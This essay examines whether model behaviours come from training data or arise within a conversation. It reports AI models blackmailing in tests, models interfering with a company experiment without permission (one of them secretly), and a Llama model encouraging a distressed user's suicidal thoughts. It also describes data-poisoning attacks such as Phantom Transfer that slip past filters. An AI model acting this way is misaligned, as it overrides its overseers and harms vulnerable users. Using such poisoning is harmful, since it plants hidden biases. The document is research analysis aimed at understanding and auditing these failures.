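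The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues note that models continued to improve during RL, including one that had not received the special documents, which suggests that RL was not encouraging blackmail. But these runs used only tasks designed to reduce harmful behaviour, so they cannot show what the much larger body of training on coding and other skills did. Replacing the SFT responses was enough to remove blackmail in Gemini, so data from after pretraining can matter a great deal in at least one other model.

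Anthropic's public statement went further than citing a gap in training. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The success of stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't establish this, because they could lower the blackmail rate whether the model had learned to blackmail from science fiction, from accounts of human blackmailers or from general reasoning about how to achieve a goal.

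A better test would change the hostile text itself and train models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios about AI. For only one of the two sets of scenarios, they had written matching synthetic documents, including news articles and stories, in which an AI chose well or badly. The table gives the rate of bad choices before post-training.

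| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The results give Anthropic's belief some support, since removing text about AI made bad choices less common. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so removing the hostile text may not account for the whole reduction. Adding more hostile documents had a modest effect, and only on the scenarios they matched. Adding positive documents lowered the rate of bad choices on those scenarios by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 points for removing text about AI. The effect of adding positive documents is therefore a poor guide to how much hostile ones contributed to the problem.

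After post-training, the model with extra hostile documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on unfiltered text, though Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents in some other ways had lasting harmful effects. Their scenarios were also single questions with two possible answers, and a model that picks the bad answer in such a test might not carry out blackmail over a series of emails.

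### Auditing what is absent

To look for gaps, an auditor can sort the training examples by situation and compare them with those the model will encounter in use. The categories might include whether the model has tools, who faces the dilemma, how many turns the conversation lasts and how the partner behaves. The tutor's data might contain thousands of dialogues with one correction, a few dozen with two and none with five. Influence scores could not reveal this gap, because they rank only the examples in the dataset.

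An empty category doesn't show that a model will fail there, since models often generalise well from neighbouring cases. The auditor has to test the model in that situation and, if it fails, add suitable examples and retrain. Even then, the model may improve only in situations similar to the new examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

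Developers also can't list every relevant category in advance. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for failures and found several unrelated to blackmail. In one scenario, a fictional AI company was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20. The researchers refined the scenarios to produce failures, and the results don't show what was missing from any model's training. They do show that solving the blackmail problem was not enough to make agents reliable in general.

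### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Model-written training data can change a model's behaviour even when the data is complete and reads as harmless. Cloud and colleagues discovered one form of this, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and repeats it with open models. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply containing anything else. A student, the same model without the instruction, learns to imitate the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names cats more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

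In one of Nief and colleagues' versions, the teacher had a strong preference for wolves and the student, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on 10,000 lists. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The effect depended heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues trained adapters, as Rosser and Lee did, and the trait usually passed on best with medium-sized ones. It mostly disappeared with very large adapters and when they trained all of the model's weights.

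The trait came from the training data, but whether it appeared also depended on the system prompt, an ordinary part of the conversation history. When a student was trained with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under that prompt, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt. In students trained with Qwen's prompt, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

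An auditor could read every list and find no mention of wolves. Nief and colleagues report that another group found the effect depends on tokens where the teacher and student would predict different numbers, and that it disappears if training ignores those tokens. An auditor can therefore locate the responsible parts of the data, but only by comparing the two models' predictions.

Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon an artefact of adapters and an unstable way to pass on a trait. This fits their open models but may not fit the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Either way, the number lists rarely affect students from a different model family, which limits how far this kind of learning could spread.

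### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this effect that crosses between model families. The researchers told Gemma 3 12B to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving very short answers to ordinary requests. A program removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A language model that knew about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any in which it detected even slight positive feeling towards the target. One surviving answer defined an API as "A software intermediary."

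They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and other models on the surviving answers, then asked them 50 questions, such as what their favourite country was. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on Gemma's answers, including after further attempts to clean the data.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
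|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same as their false alarm rate on clean data. These kinds of filter can work, since they caught every example of a conventional attack that used a strange trigger word. The attack also worked on more than one student model. After training on a similar dataset promoting Reagan, Qwen3 14B named him in 96% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, though Gemma 4 12B did so in only 6%.

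Whether this is still subliminal learning depends on how much meaning the filtered text retains. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the method, acknowledges that the set-up "isn't strictly subliminal". The text promoting Stalin often used the phrase "forging ahead", and the text promoting New York recommended public transport as a response to climate change. One commenter preferred to call the effect "subtle generalization" and to reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models.

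Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 an edited copy of the post and 1,000 examples from each of the five datasets, with the obvious ones removed. Claude identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had run a similar test on the three datasets it identified, without explaining subliminal learning, and Claude recognised only Stalin. A capable reader can evidently recover some of the meaning, especially with a hint about what to look for.

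In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov and colleagues reply that the attack survives both a judge that removes anything related to the target and a paraphraser that changes the wording. They conclude that neither recognisable examples nor particular phrases alone account for the effect, and admit they don't know what carries it. Deliberately obvious text also worked less well in one experiment. When they produced pro-target answers by altering Gemma's activations instead of its instructions, student models picked up much less of the preference.

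These results do not rule out weak clues in the meaning of thousands of examples. Paraphrasing preserves what an answer says, and a judge removes only the examples where it detects a connection. If a clue in each answer differed between biased and clean data by 0.05 standard deviations, a reader could identify the dataset from one answer about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Averaging the clue over 10,000 independent answers would raise this to more than 99%. Fine-tuning could combine the clues in a similar way.

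There is some evidence that individual examples carry faint traces of the bias. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on the four biased datasets and a clean one, and it chose the right source about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% by guessing. The classifier may have been responding to style, but transfer between unrelated models also suggests that the traces involve associations many models learn from the same human language. On this evidence, "subtle generalisation" seems the better name for Phantom Transfer, while the number lists still need a separate explanation.

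An auditor of model-written data needs to know which model wrote each example and under what instructions. Comparing whole datasets may reveal a slant that no single example does. Draganov and colleagues also recommend testing the trained model. When they questioned their model directly about its preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly after a mention of Reagan, because the questioner would have to bring him up.

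### Is this still a dataset audit?

A defender of dataset audits could answer that rewards, rollouts and coverage are all part of the record of how a model learned, so examining them is still auditing its data. Under this wider definition, an audit would examine the text, its origin, the model's own rollouts, the rewards they received and the range of situations they covered.

This wider definition has practical advantages. OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing saved responses and their scores, which is close to what an auditor does with a preference dataset. A company that accepts the definition would also know to keep its rollouts and record which model wrote its training examples. Without those records, it might discover an odd habit two versions later and be unable to trace it.

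But accepting this definition also means giving up much of the original claim that a developer could explain a behaviour by finding the examples that taught it. A reward is a rule, and its effect depends on what the model writes. The same prompts and reward could lead one model to mention goblins but not another that never used the word. The effect of the lists of numbers also depends on the student, the size of its adapter and the system prompt.

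Missing coverage is even harder to fit into the definition, because nothing in a dataset shows which of its countless omissions matter. Anthropic discovered a problem with its safety training through a behavioural test in which a model used email, and only then considered what the training lacked.

If "data" is defined to include everything that affects the weights, the claim that data explains what a model has learned becomes true almost by definition and no longer helps anyone decide where to look. It is also still a claim about learning, and even a complete record showing that the tutor had never trained on more than two corrections in a row could not show how the tutor replies to a third, or whether an apology at that point makes despair more likely at the fourth. To find out, the developer has to run the conversation and vary what the student and the tutor say.

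## Changing the conversation to find what starts and sustains the behaviour

Researchers can test whether an apology makes the tutor more likely to despair by changing the apology in a recorded conversation and letting the tutor continue from there. This method, called counterfactual replay, does not change the model's weights. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the changed words must be the cause.

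### How counterfactual replay works

Suppose the tutor first despaired in its third reply and the student went on rejecting every answer. The researchers save the whole trajectory, along with the system prompt and any stored memory. They replace the third reply with a calm one, keep everything before it and delete the tutor's later replies. The tutor then writes those replies again, say 100 times. The researchers also regenerate them 100 times from the original third reply, because the recorded ending is only one of many that could have followed it. If h is the original history and h′ the edited one, then

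effect of the original reply = P(despondent later reply | h) − P(despondent later reply | h′)

With 100 replays of each version, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points. The result applies only to this conversation, so the researchers need to repeat the procedure on many others.

In the made-up numbers used earlier, a rejected tutor gives a despondent reply with probability 0.8 if its previous reply was despondent and 0.1 if it was calm. The edit therefore lowers the chance of a despondent fourth reply by 70 percentage points. The difference shrinks by 30% with each later reply, because the tutor sometimes becomes despondent again in the edited conversation and sometimes recovers in the original. By the eighth reply the difference is only 17 points, so a researcher who checked only the end of the conversation could miss most of the effect.

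Editing the conversation at different points helps separate what starts the behaviour from what sustains it. Changing the student's words before the third reply tests what starts the despondency, and changing them afterwards tests whether the student keeps it going. Researchers can also change things other than the student's words.

| Element | Example of an edit | What a fall in despondency would suggest |
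|---|---|---|
| The student's words | "That's wrong" becomes "go on" | Rejection contributes |
| The tutor's earlier replies | A despondent reply becomes a calm one | The tutor's own words contribute |
| The system prompt | Delete an instruction to be humble | The developer's instructions contribute |
| Stored memory | Delete a note about the student's past complaints | Earlier sessions contribute |

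Researchers must also decide how the student responds after an edit. Reusing the student's recorded messages isolates the effect on the tutor, but the student may then say "stop apologising" to a tutor that hasn't apologised. Having a simulated student write new replies includes the student's reaction, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Lost information and commitment to earlier answers

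A model that does badly late in a conversation may have lost track of what the user told it, or it may be holding on to an answer it gave too early. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran experiments that help to separate these explanations. They split each of 600 instructions from tests of coding, maths and four other tasks into pieces. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn.

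Across 15 models, splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39%. The rewording accounted for little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, scored 95% as well as they did on the original instructions. The models kept most of their ability, since their scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled.

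In another condition, the user ended the conversation by restating every piece in one message. If lost information were the only problem, this should have made scores as high as they were with the bulleted list. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Bulleted list only | Pieces over several turns | Pieces, then a full restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
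| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The restatement recovered about half of the loss. The rest must come from something earlier in the conversation, and the models' own answers are an obvious candidate. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those solutions. This split is approximate because the restatement also gave the model an extra attempt.

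Splitting a translation task caused no such drop. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones, so an early answer does little harm there.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a gap between what users intend and what models understand, not from a lack of ability. They report that their method substantially reduced it. Their explanation is a better fit for the half of the drop that a restatement recovers than for the half that remains.

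### Replacing a model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested the effect of earlier replies. They gave split instructions from the same six kinds of task to GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the recorded user messages, and had the model write its final reply again.

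Removing the five models' earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041 for the increase. Splitting the instructions had lowered the models' scores by an average of about 0.19, so this recovered roughly a seventh of the loss.

The average change is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because a draft program contains work worth keeping. DeepSeek's scores fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

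The edit also made the history shorter, which might have raised scores by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The short replacements raised the average score by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so a shorter history does not explain the improvement.

To find out which replies mattered, they took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly hurt the model's performance. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the replies after it. The average gain was 0.148. At least one replacement improved the score in 63.7% of the conversations, and at least one turned failure into success in 48.4% of those with right or wrong answers. In an average conversation, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8%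 did harm. Most of the conversations that could be improved had several helpful replacements, so the result usually didn't depend on a single reply. Replies near the end were no more important than earlier ones.

The 63.7% and 48.4% probably overstate the influence of individual replies. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck. If an unedited rerun had a 5% chance of success, six reruns would have a 26% chance of at least one success. They also compared each edited conversation's score with the original score, not with scores from unedited reruns. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, 17 changed category (helpful, harmful or neither) at least once, so chance did play some part. The average over all 2,973 conversations does not have this selection problem.

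In Qwen3-14B, replacements that improved the score changed the model's activations at later user messages more than replacements in the same conversation that didn't affect the score. But no single internal measure identified the important replies across all the tasks.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the recorded user messages fixed, although a real user would have answered a changed reply differently. This matters less in their tests, where the user mainly supplies the next piece of a prepared instruction, than it does for the tutor, where a calm third reply might have led to a "thank you" instead of another rejection. In the made-up numbers, the chance of a despondent fourth reply would then be 0.01, not 0.1, so replaying the recorded rejection would underestimate the benefit of staying calm.

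### How newer models perform

The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Python coding improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. In Li and colleagues' tests, splitting the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average score by 0.137, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

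Newer models lose less accuracy when users add information than when they change the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who added details, corrected earlier ones or switched to a related task. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on maths problems when it received the whole problem at once. It scored 96% when the user added two details in later messages, 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice, and 80.5% when the user made two changes of each kind, six in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on a software engineering test with the same six changes.

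Part of the difficulty is working out what the user now wants. GPT-5.1 correctly stated the current request 82% of the time after two switches, compared with 98% after two added details. Tack and colleagues also added an exact summary of the current request to every message. On database queries with switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. The remaining gap might reflect interference from the earlier conversation, but it is only five questions out of 100.

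A model's score may fall during a conversation because the later questions are harder, rather than because of the conversation itself. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. To check whether harder questions explain the drop, researchers could rewrite each follow-up question so that it makes sense by itself and ask it in a new conversation.

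### Does one reply lead to another like it?

Task scores don't show whether a particular behaviour sustains itself. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied three that might: refusing a request, hallucinating (giving false or nonsensical answers) and sycophancy, or deferring to the user's opinion. They ran conversations made of similar questions and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour. They then calculated

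persistence = P(behaviour | behaviour in the previous reply) + P(no behaviour | none in the previous reply)

The sum is 1 if the previous reply doesn't help predict the next one. For the tutor under constant rejection, it is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. The excess over 1, here 0.7, is the share of an edit's effect that carries over from each turn to the next.

The averages for three open models were all above 1, and refusal seemed the most persistent. But a model may refuse two similar questions in a row because both are harmful, even if its first refusal has no influence on the second. Simhi and colleagues therefore also asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question after different earlier behaviour and compared its replies. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two probabilities from that test. Each cell gives the results for two sets of questions.

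| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row, three models | Question held fixed, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the persistence of refusal came from the questions, while sycophancy depended more on the model's own history. Persistence also declined when the researchers shuffled the questions. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would have the same effect.

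GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern when asked similar questions in a row. Their persistence ranged from 1.02 to 1.14 for hallucination and from 0.99 to 1.40 for sycophancy.

Simhi and colleagues describe models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. They averaged a model's activations over replies with the behaviour and over replies without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with wider angles usually persisted more (correlation 0.78). But when the researchers shuffled the questions, the persistence mostly disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a wide angle alone is not enough to keep a model in a behaviour.

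### The Assistant Axis

The activations can also show whether a whole persona is changing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant persona.

For each of 275 roles, including consultant, prophet and ghost, they used five system prompts and 240 questions to collect 1,200 replies. A judge model removed replies that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the rest, and did the same for replies that the model gave as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

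v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

They also found the direction along which the roles varied most, without specifying which persona was the default. This direction was similar to v, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other.

To measure drift, they averaged the activations over each reply in a conversation and calculated how far along the axis the result lay. If x is that average and |v| the length of v, then

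position = (x · v) / |v|

A falling position means the model is moving away from its assistant persona. Coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end. The models often drifted when users disclosed strong emotions or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

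Drift might merely accompany harmful replies without causing them, so the researchers intervened on it. Their method, activation capping, sets limits on the position. When an activation crosses a limit c, the method moves it back along the axis:

new activation = old activation + (c − position) × v/|v|

Capping changes the activation only along the axis. It made harmful and bizarre replies less common without reducing the models' abilities, and it made the conversation with the distressed user less harmful. This is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to such replies. To find out which messages or replies cause the movement, researchers would still have to edit the conversation and see whether the model drifts less.

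The axis might also help explain the spiritual conversations between copies of a model. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations far from the assistant end, the models often became mystical and theatrical. They didn't study Claude, but some models with public weights, such as Qwen3 235B, also reach the spiritual state in conversation with themselves. Researchers could cap these models' activations and see whether they still reach it.

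### People whose delusions grew

Researchers can rerun a model on an edited conversation, but they cannot rerun the person who was talking to it. Understanding AI describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had used ChatGPT for several years for things like recipes. In May 2025, a question about pi turned into a philosophical discussion, and Brooks suggested that scientists were taking "a 2D approach to a 4D world". GPT-4o called this "incredibly insightful". A researcher could replace the compliment with a sceptical reply, but Brooks might then have written quite different messages, which the researcher could not infer from the recorded ones.

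*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations had gone wrong in some way. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. In four, the users seemed to feel they had supernatural powers. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the material.

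The logs record what real users wrote and in what order. They can't show how often such spirals happen, because the study selected people who had experienced one. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a chatbot's agreement may strengthen a belief, but a growing belief may also lead the user to write messages that prompt more agreement. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but that doesn't show it is more dangerous than other models. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions, and the study had too little data to compare the two.

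In a simulation, researchers can control who talks to which model. *AI Psychosis* (2026) creates simulated users from the Reddit posts of two matched groups of people, has each user talk to GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and tracks delusion-related language from turn to turn. Because the same users talk to all three models, a consistent difference between the conversations would have to come from the models. But a simulated user doesn't hold beliefs as a person does, and its language may become more delusional only because it is continuing the text before it. Simulated users can also be more repetitive than people. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), assistants prompted to act as users do nothing but repeat earlier information in 36 to 57% of their turns, compared with 33% for people.

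Researchers could connect the two kinds of study by replaying a real log. They would replace one flattering reply, then regenerate only the chatbot's next reply to the user's recorded message. This would test whether flattery leads to more flattery, without requiring them to invent the user's later responses. Measuring how flattery affects users' beliefs would require an experiment with people, perhaps one that randomly assigns some of them a less agreeable chatbot, since deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical.

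### System prompts and memory

A system prompt remains in the history at every turn, so it can both start and sustain a behaviour. Researchers can separate these effects by removing the prompt halfway through a conversation. If the behaviour continues, the prompt may have started it but is no longer needed to sustain it.

The size of a system prompt's effect varies widely. The system prompt largely determined whether student models mentioned wolves after training on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. In Ko and Geiping's debates, however, neutral instructions did not remove the differences between models.

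One message can sometimes have a similar effect. Understanding AI recounts that in 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and being legally required to worship it. The chatbot adopted this persona and threatened users who objected. The opening message was enough to start the behaviour, so a test of single prompts could have found it. Replay would still help show whether the objections made the behaviour worse.

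Stored memory may help explain why a behaviour recurs across sessions. The 19 people in the chat-log study averaged about 250 conversations each, so a delusional theme had many chances to return. It might have returned because the user raised it again, because the chatbot had notes from an earlier session or because the model tends towards such themes anyway. To separate these causes, researchers could start new sessions with the same message and give the model its stored memory, no memory or a memory of an unrelated conversation.

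None of the replay and multi-turn experiments by Laban, Li, Simhi, Tack and their colleagues varies memory in this way. Tack and colleagues call their summaries a memory mechanism, but added them within a single conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a finished self-dialogue changed a model's later survey answers while the dialogue remained in context, so a stored summary of it could plausibly have a similar effect. The effect could also be much weaker, since a summary may preserve the subject without the tone.

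### Why replay cannot identify the training cause

Replaying conversations with some turns changed can give strong evidence about what starts and sustains a behaviour in a particular model and range of conversations. If changing the student's first rejections prevents the tutor's despondency, rejection helps to start it. If replacing the tutor's own replies with calm ones ends the despondency, even though the student still rejects every answer, the original replies helped to sustain it.

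But suppose three tutors are equally likely to give a despondent reply after any given history. One learned this from dialogues in which an assistant despaired, and another from a reward for modesty. The third had no training on repeated corrections and fell back on habits from pretraining. Every replay would give the same results for all three, apart from chance, because replay measures only how a tutor responds to a history. Editing the conversation therefore could not reveal which tutor had which training.

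Lu and colleagues have some evidence about where the Assistant Axis came from, but they got it by comparing different sets of weights. When they ran the chat model's replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same main directions of variation among roles. This suggests that the model learned to distinguish these personas during pretraining. The comparison doesn't identify which documents the model learned them from, or explain why post-training left the assistant persona so easy to displace.

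## Separating what models recall from what their interaction produces

A behaviour that appears only in conversation may still come from the model's training data. The despondent tutor's own replies might push it towards despair, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story about a hopeless tutor. Researchers have argued over a similar question about naming games, in which players try to agree on a name without anyone in charge.

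### Groups that agree on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and paired them at random. In each meeting, both agents chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, but the agents weren't told that they belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama), the groups came to use a single letter.

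Because every letter carried the same reward, groups should have settled on each about equally often, but they settled on some far more often than others. Individual preference can cause this. When the whole alphabet was available, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, and their groups settled on A. When Claude agents instead chose from ten letters that didn't include A, their first choices showed no significant preference, but their groups still favoured particular letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

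To find its source, they reduced the options to Q and M and recorded what Llama 3.1 70B chose given different memories. It chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. After a match it almost always kept the same name, and after a single mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. After two mismatches, however, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. These two figures would have been the same if the model had treated the names as interchangeable.

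Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute the bias to interaction because it was absent from the first choice. But a researcher could detect the same asymmetry in one agent by giving it a fixed prompt that describes two mismatches. The tendency is already in the weights, and the meetings produce the memories that trigger it. It doesn't require instruction tuning, since a version of Llama 3.1 70B without it had no initial preference between two random strings but strongly favoured one by the second meeting.

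### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing published research. They gave 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would settle on one option, though many models did predict this.

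Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code keeps only the matched name after a success, which makes further matches on that name more likely whatever the model does. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the game. They add that agreement within pairs can hinder agreement across a group, since different pairs may settle on different names.

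When asked whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, several models always answered one person. The published research mostly concerns populations, so the models did not seem to be applying its conclusions. The groups' behaviour also differed from a memorised outcome. A few agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one without such agents.

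These are good arguments against the idea that the models remembered how the game ends, but weaker ones against the idea that training taught them how to play. An agent could have learned from papers on game theory, or from the many ordinary descriptions of people reaching agreement, to keep a name that works and otherwise copy its partner. A group of such agents could converge on a name and later change it.

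Barrie and Törnberg's questions also have a limitation, because a model that recognises a game when asked about it may not use that knowledge when playing. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave up points to hurt their partner, which is a poor strategy in a coordination game. Part of the dispute is also about the word "emergent", which Flint Ashery and colleagues use for any group-wide pattern that arises from local interactions without central control. This definition allows every agent's local behaviour to be learned.

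### Changing the game

Renaming the options is the easiest way to test for recall. When Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters naming the options with random six-character strings and reworded the prompt, biased conventions still formed, so the effect doesn't depend on familiar names. But Barrie and Törnberg point out that a model could recognise the structure of the game under any labels.

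Some researchers suggest inventing a game that the model cannot have seen. Such a game is difficult to design because it must also reveal something useful about human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can solve the problem without strict control over the training data. Even a new game that rewarded agreement would resemble many everyday situations.

A more revealing test would reverse the payoffs, so that agents earned points only for choosing different names. A group that followed the rules should then stop converging, while a group reproducing a familiar story about growing agreement would still converge. This test could rule out a fixed script but not a learned strategy, because game theorists have also written about games that reward players for being different.

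Researchers can also check whether models follow the rules of the published game. In the classical version, a listener who already knows the proposed word discards all its others, and a listener who doesn't know the word adds it to its list. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes models sometimes breaking these rules, either by rejecting a word already on their list or by replacing their whole list with a word they have never seen. Neither would happen if models reproduced the classical game exactly, though they could still be recalling it imperfectly.

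Another approach is to ask the model for its answer in isolation and see whether a group ends up in the same place. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gave agents opinions from 0 to 100 and varied the average from which a group started. In Yang's model,

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

where p is the answer towards which the language model tends anyway and κ is the strength of that tendency. If κ is 0, the agents simply average their opinions. If κ is 1, they finish at p wherever they began.

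One question was what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. Whether they started at 15 or 90, groups of Qwen agents finished near 71, the answer they gave when asked alone. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to their starting average. On debatable subjects such as remote work, all four models tested came close to pure averaging. Each figure comes from only three to five runs, but the difference between Qwen and both DeepSeek and Gemini on the water question is very large.

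For Qwen, asking one agent would have given the same answer as running the group, so interaction isn't needed to explain the group's result. The naming games are harder to explain from individual agents' answers, because a group can settle on a name that its members don't initially prefer.

### Changing the size of the group and who meets whom

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested this with 11 pairs of words and four models. A meeting between two agents with two words has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have

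1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories. The researchers measured each model's probability of choosing either word after every one of these memories. They then simulated groups whose members chose according to the resulting table, and found that these behaved much like groups of live models.

Larger groups were more predictable. Individual GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 about 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Early luck can determine the outcome in a small group, but it tends to average out in a large one, where the outcome then depends on small asymmetries in the agents' choices.

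Interaction could reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". If an agent only recalled the right answer, we wouldn't expect its answer to change as the group grew, especially since the prompt doesn't reveal the group's size. The size matters because it changes which memories the agents are likely to have.

The researchers could predict all this from single replies because there were only 1,365 memories to test. Testing every possible history would be hopeless for the maths tutor. Even if the student and the tutor each chose from only 20 possible messages, five exchanges could produce about 10 trillion histories. For such a model, running the conversation is the practical way to find out which histories it reaches.

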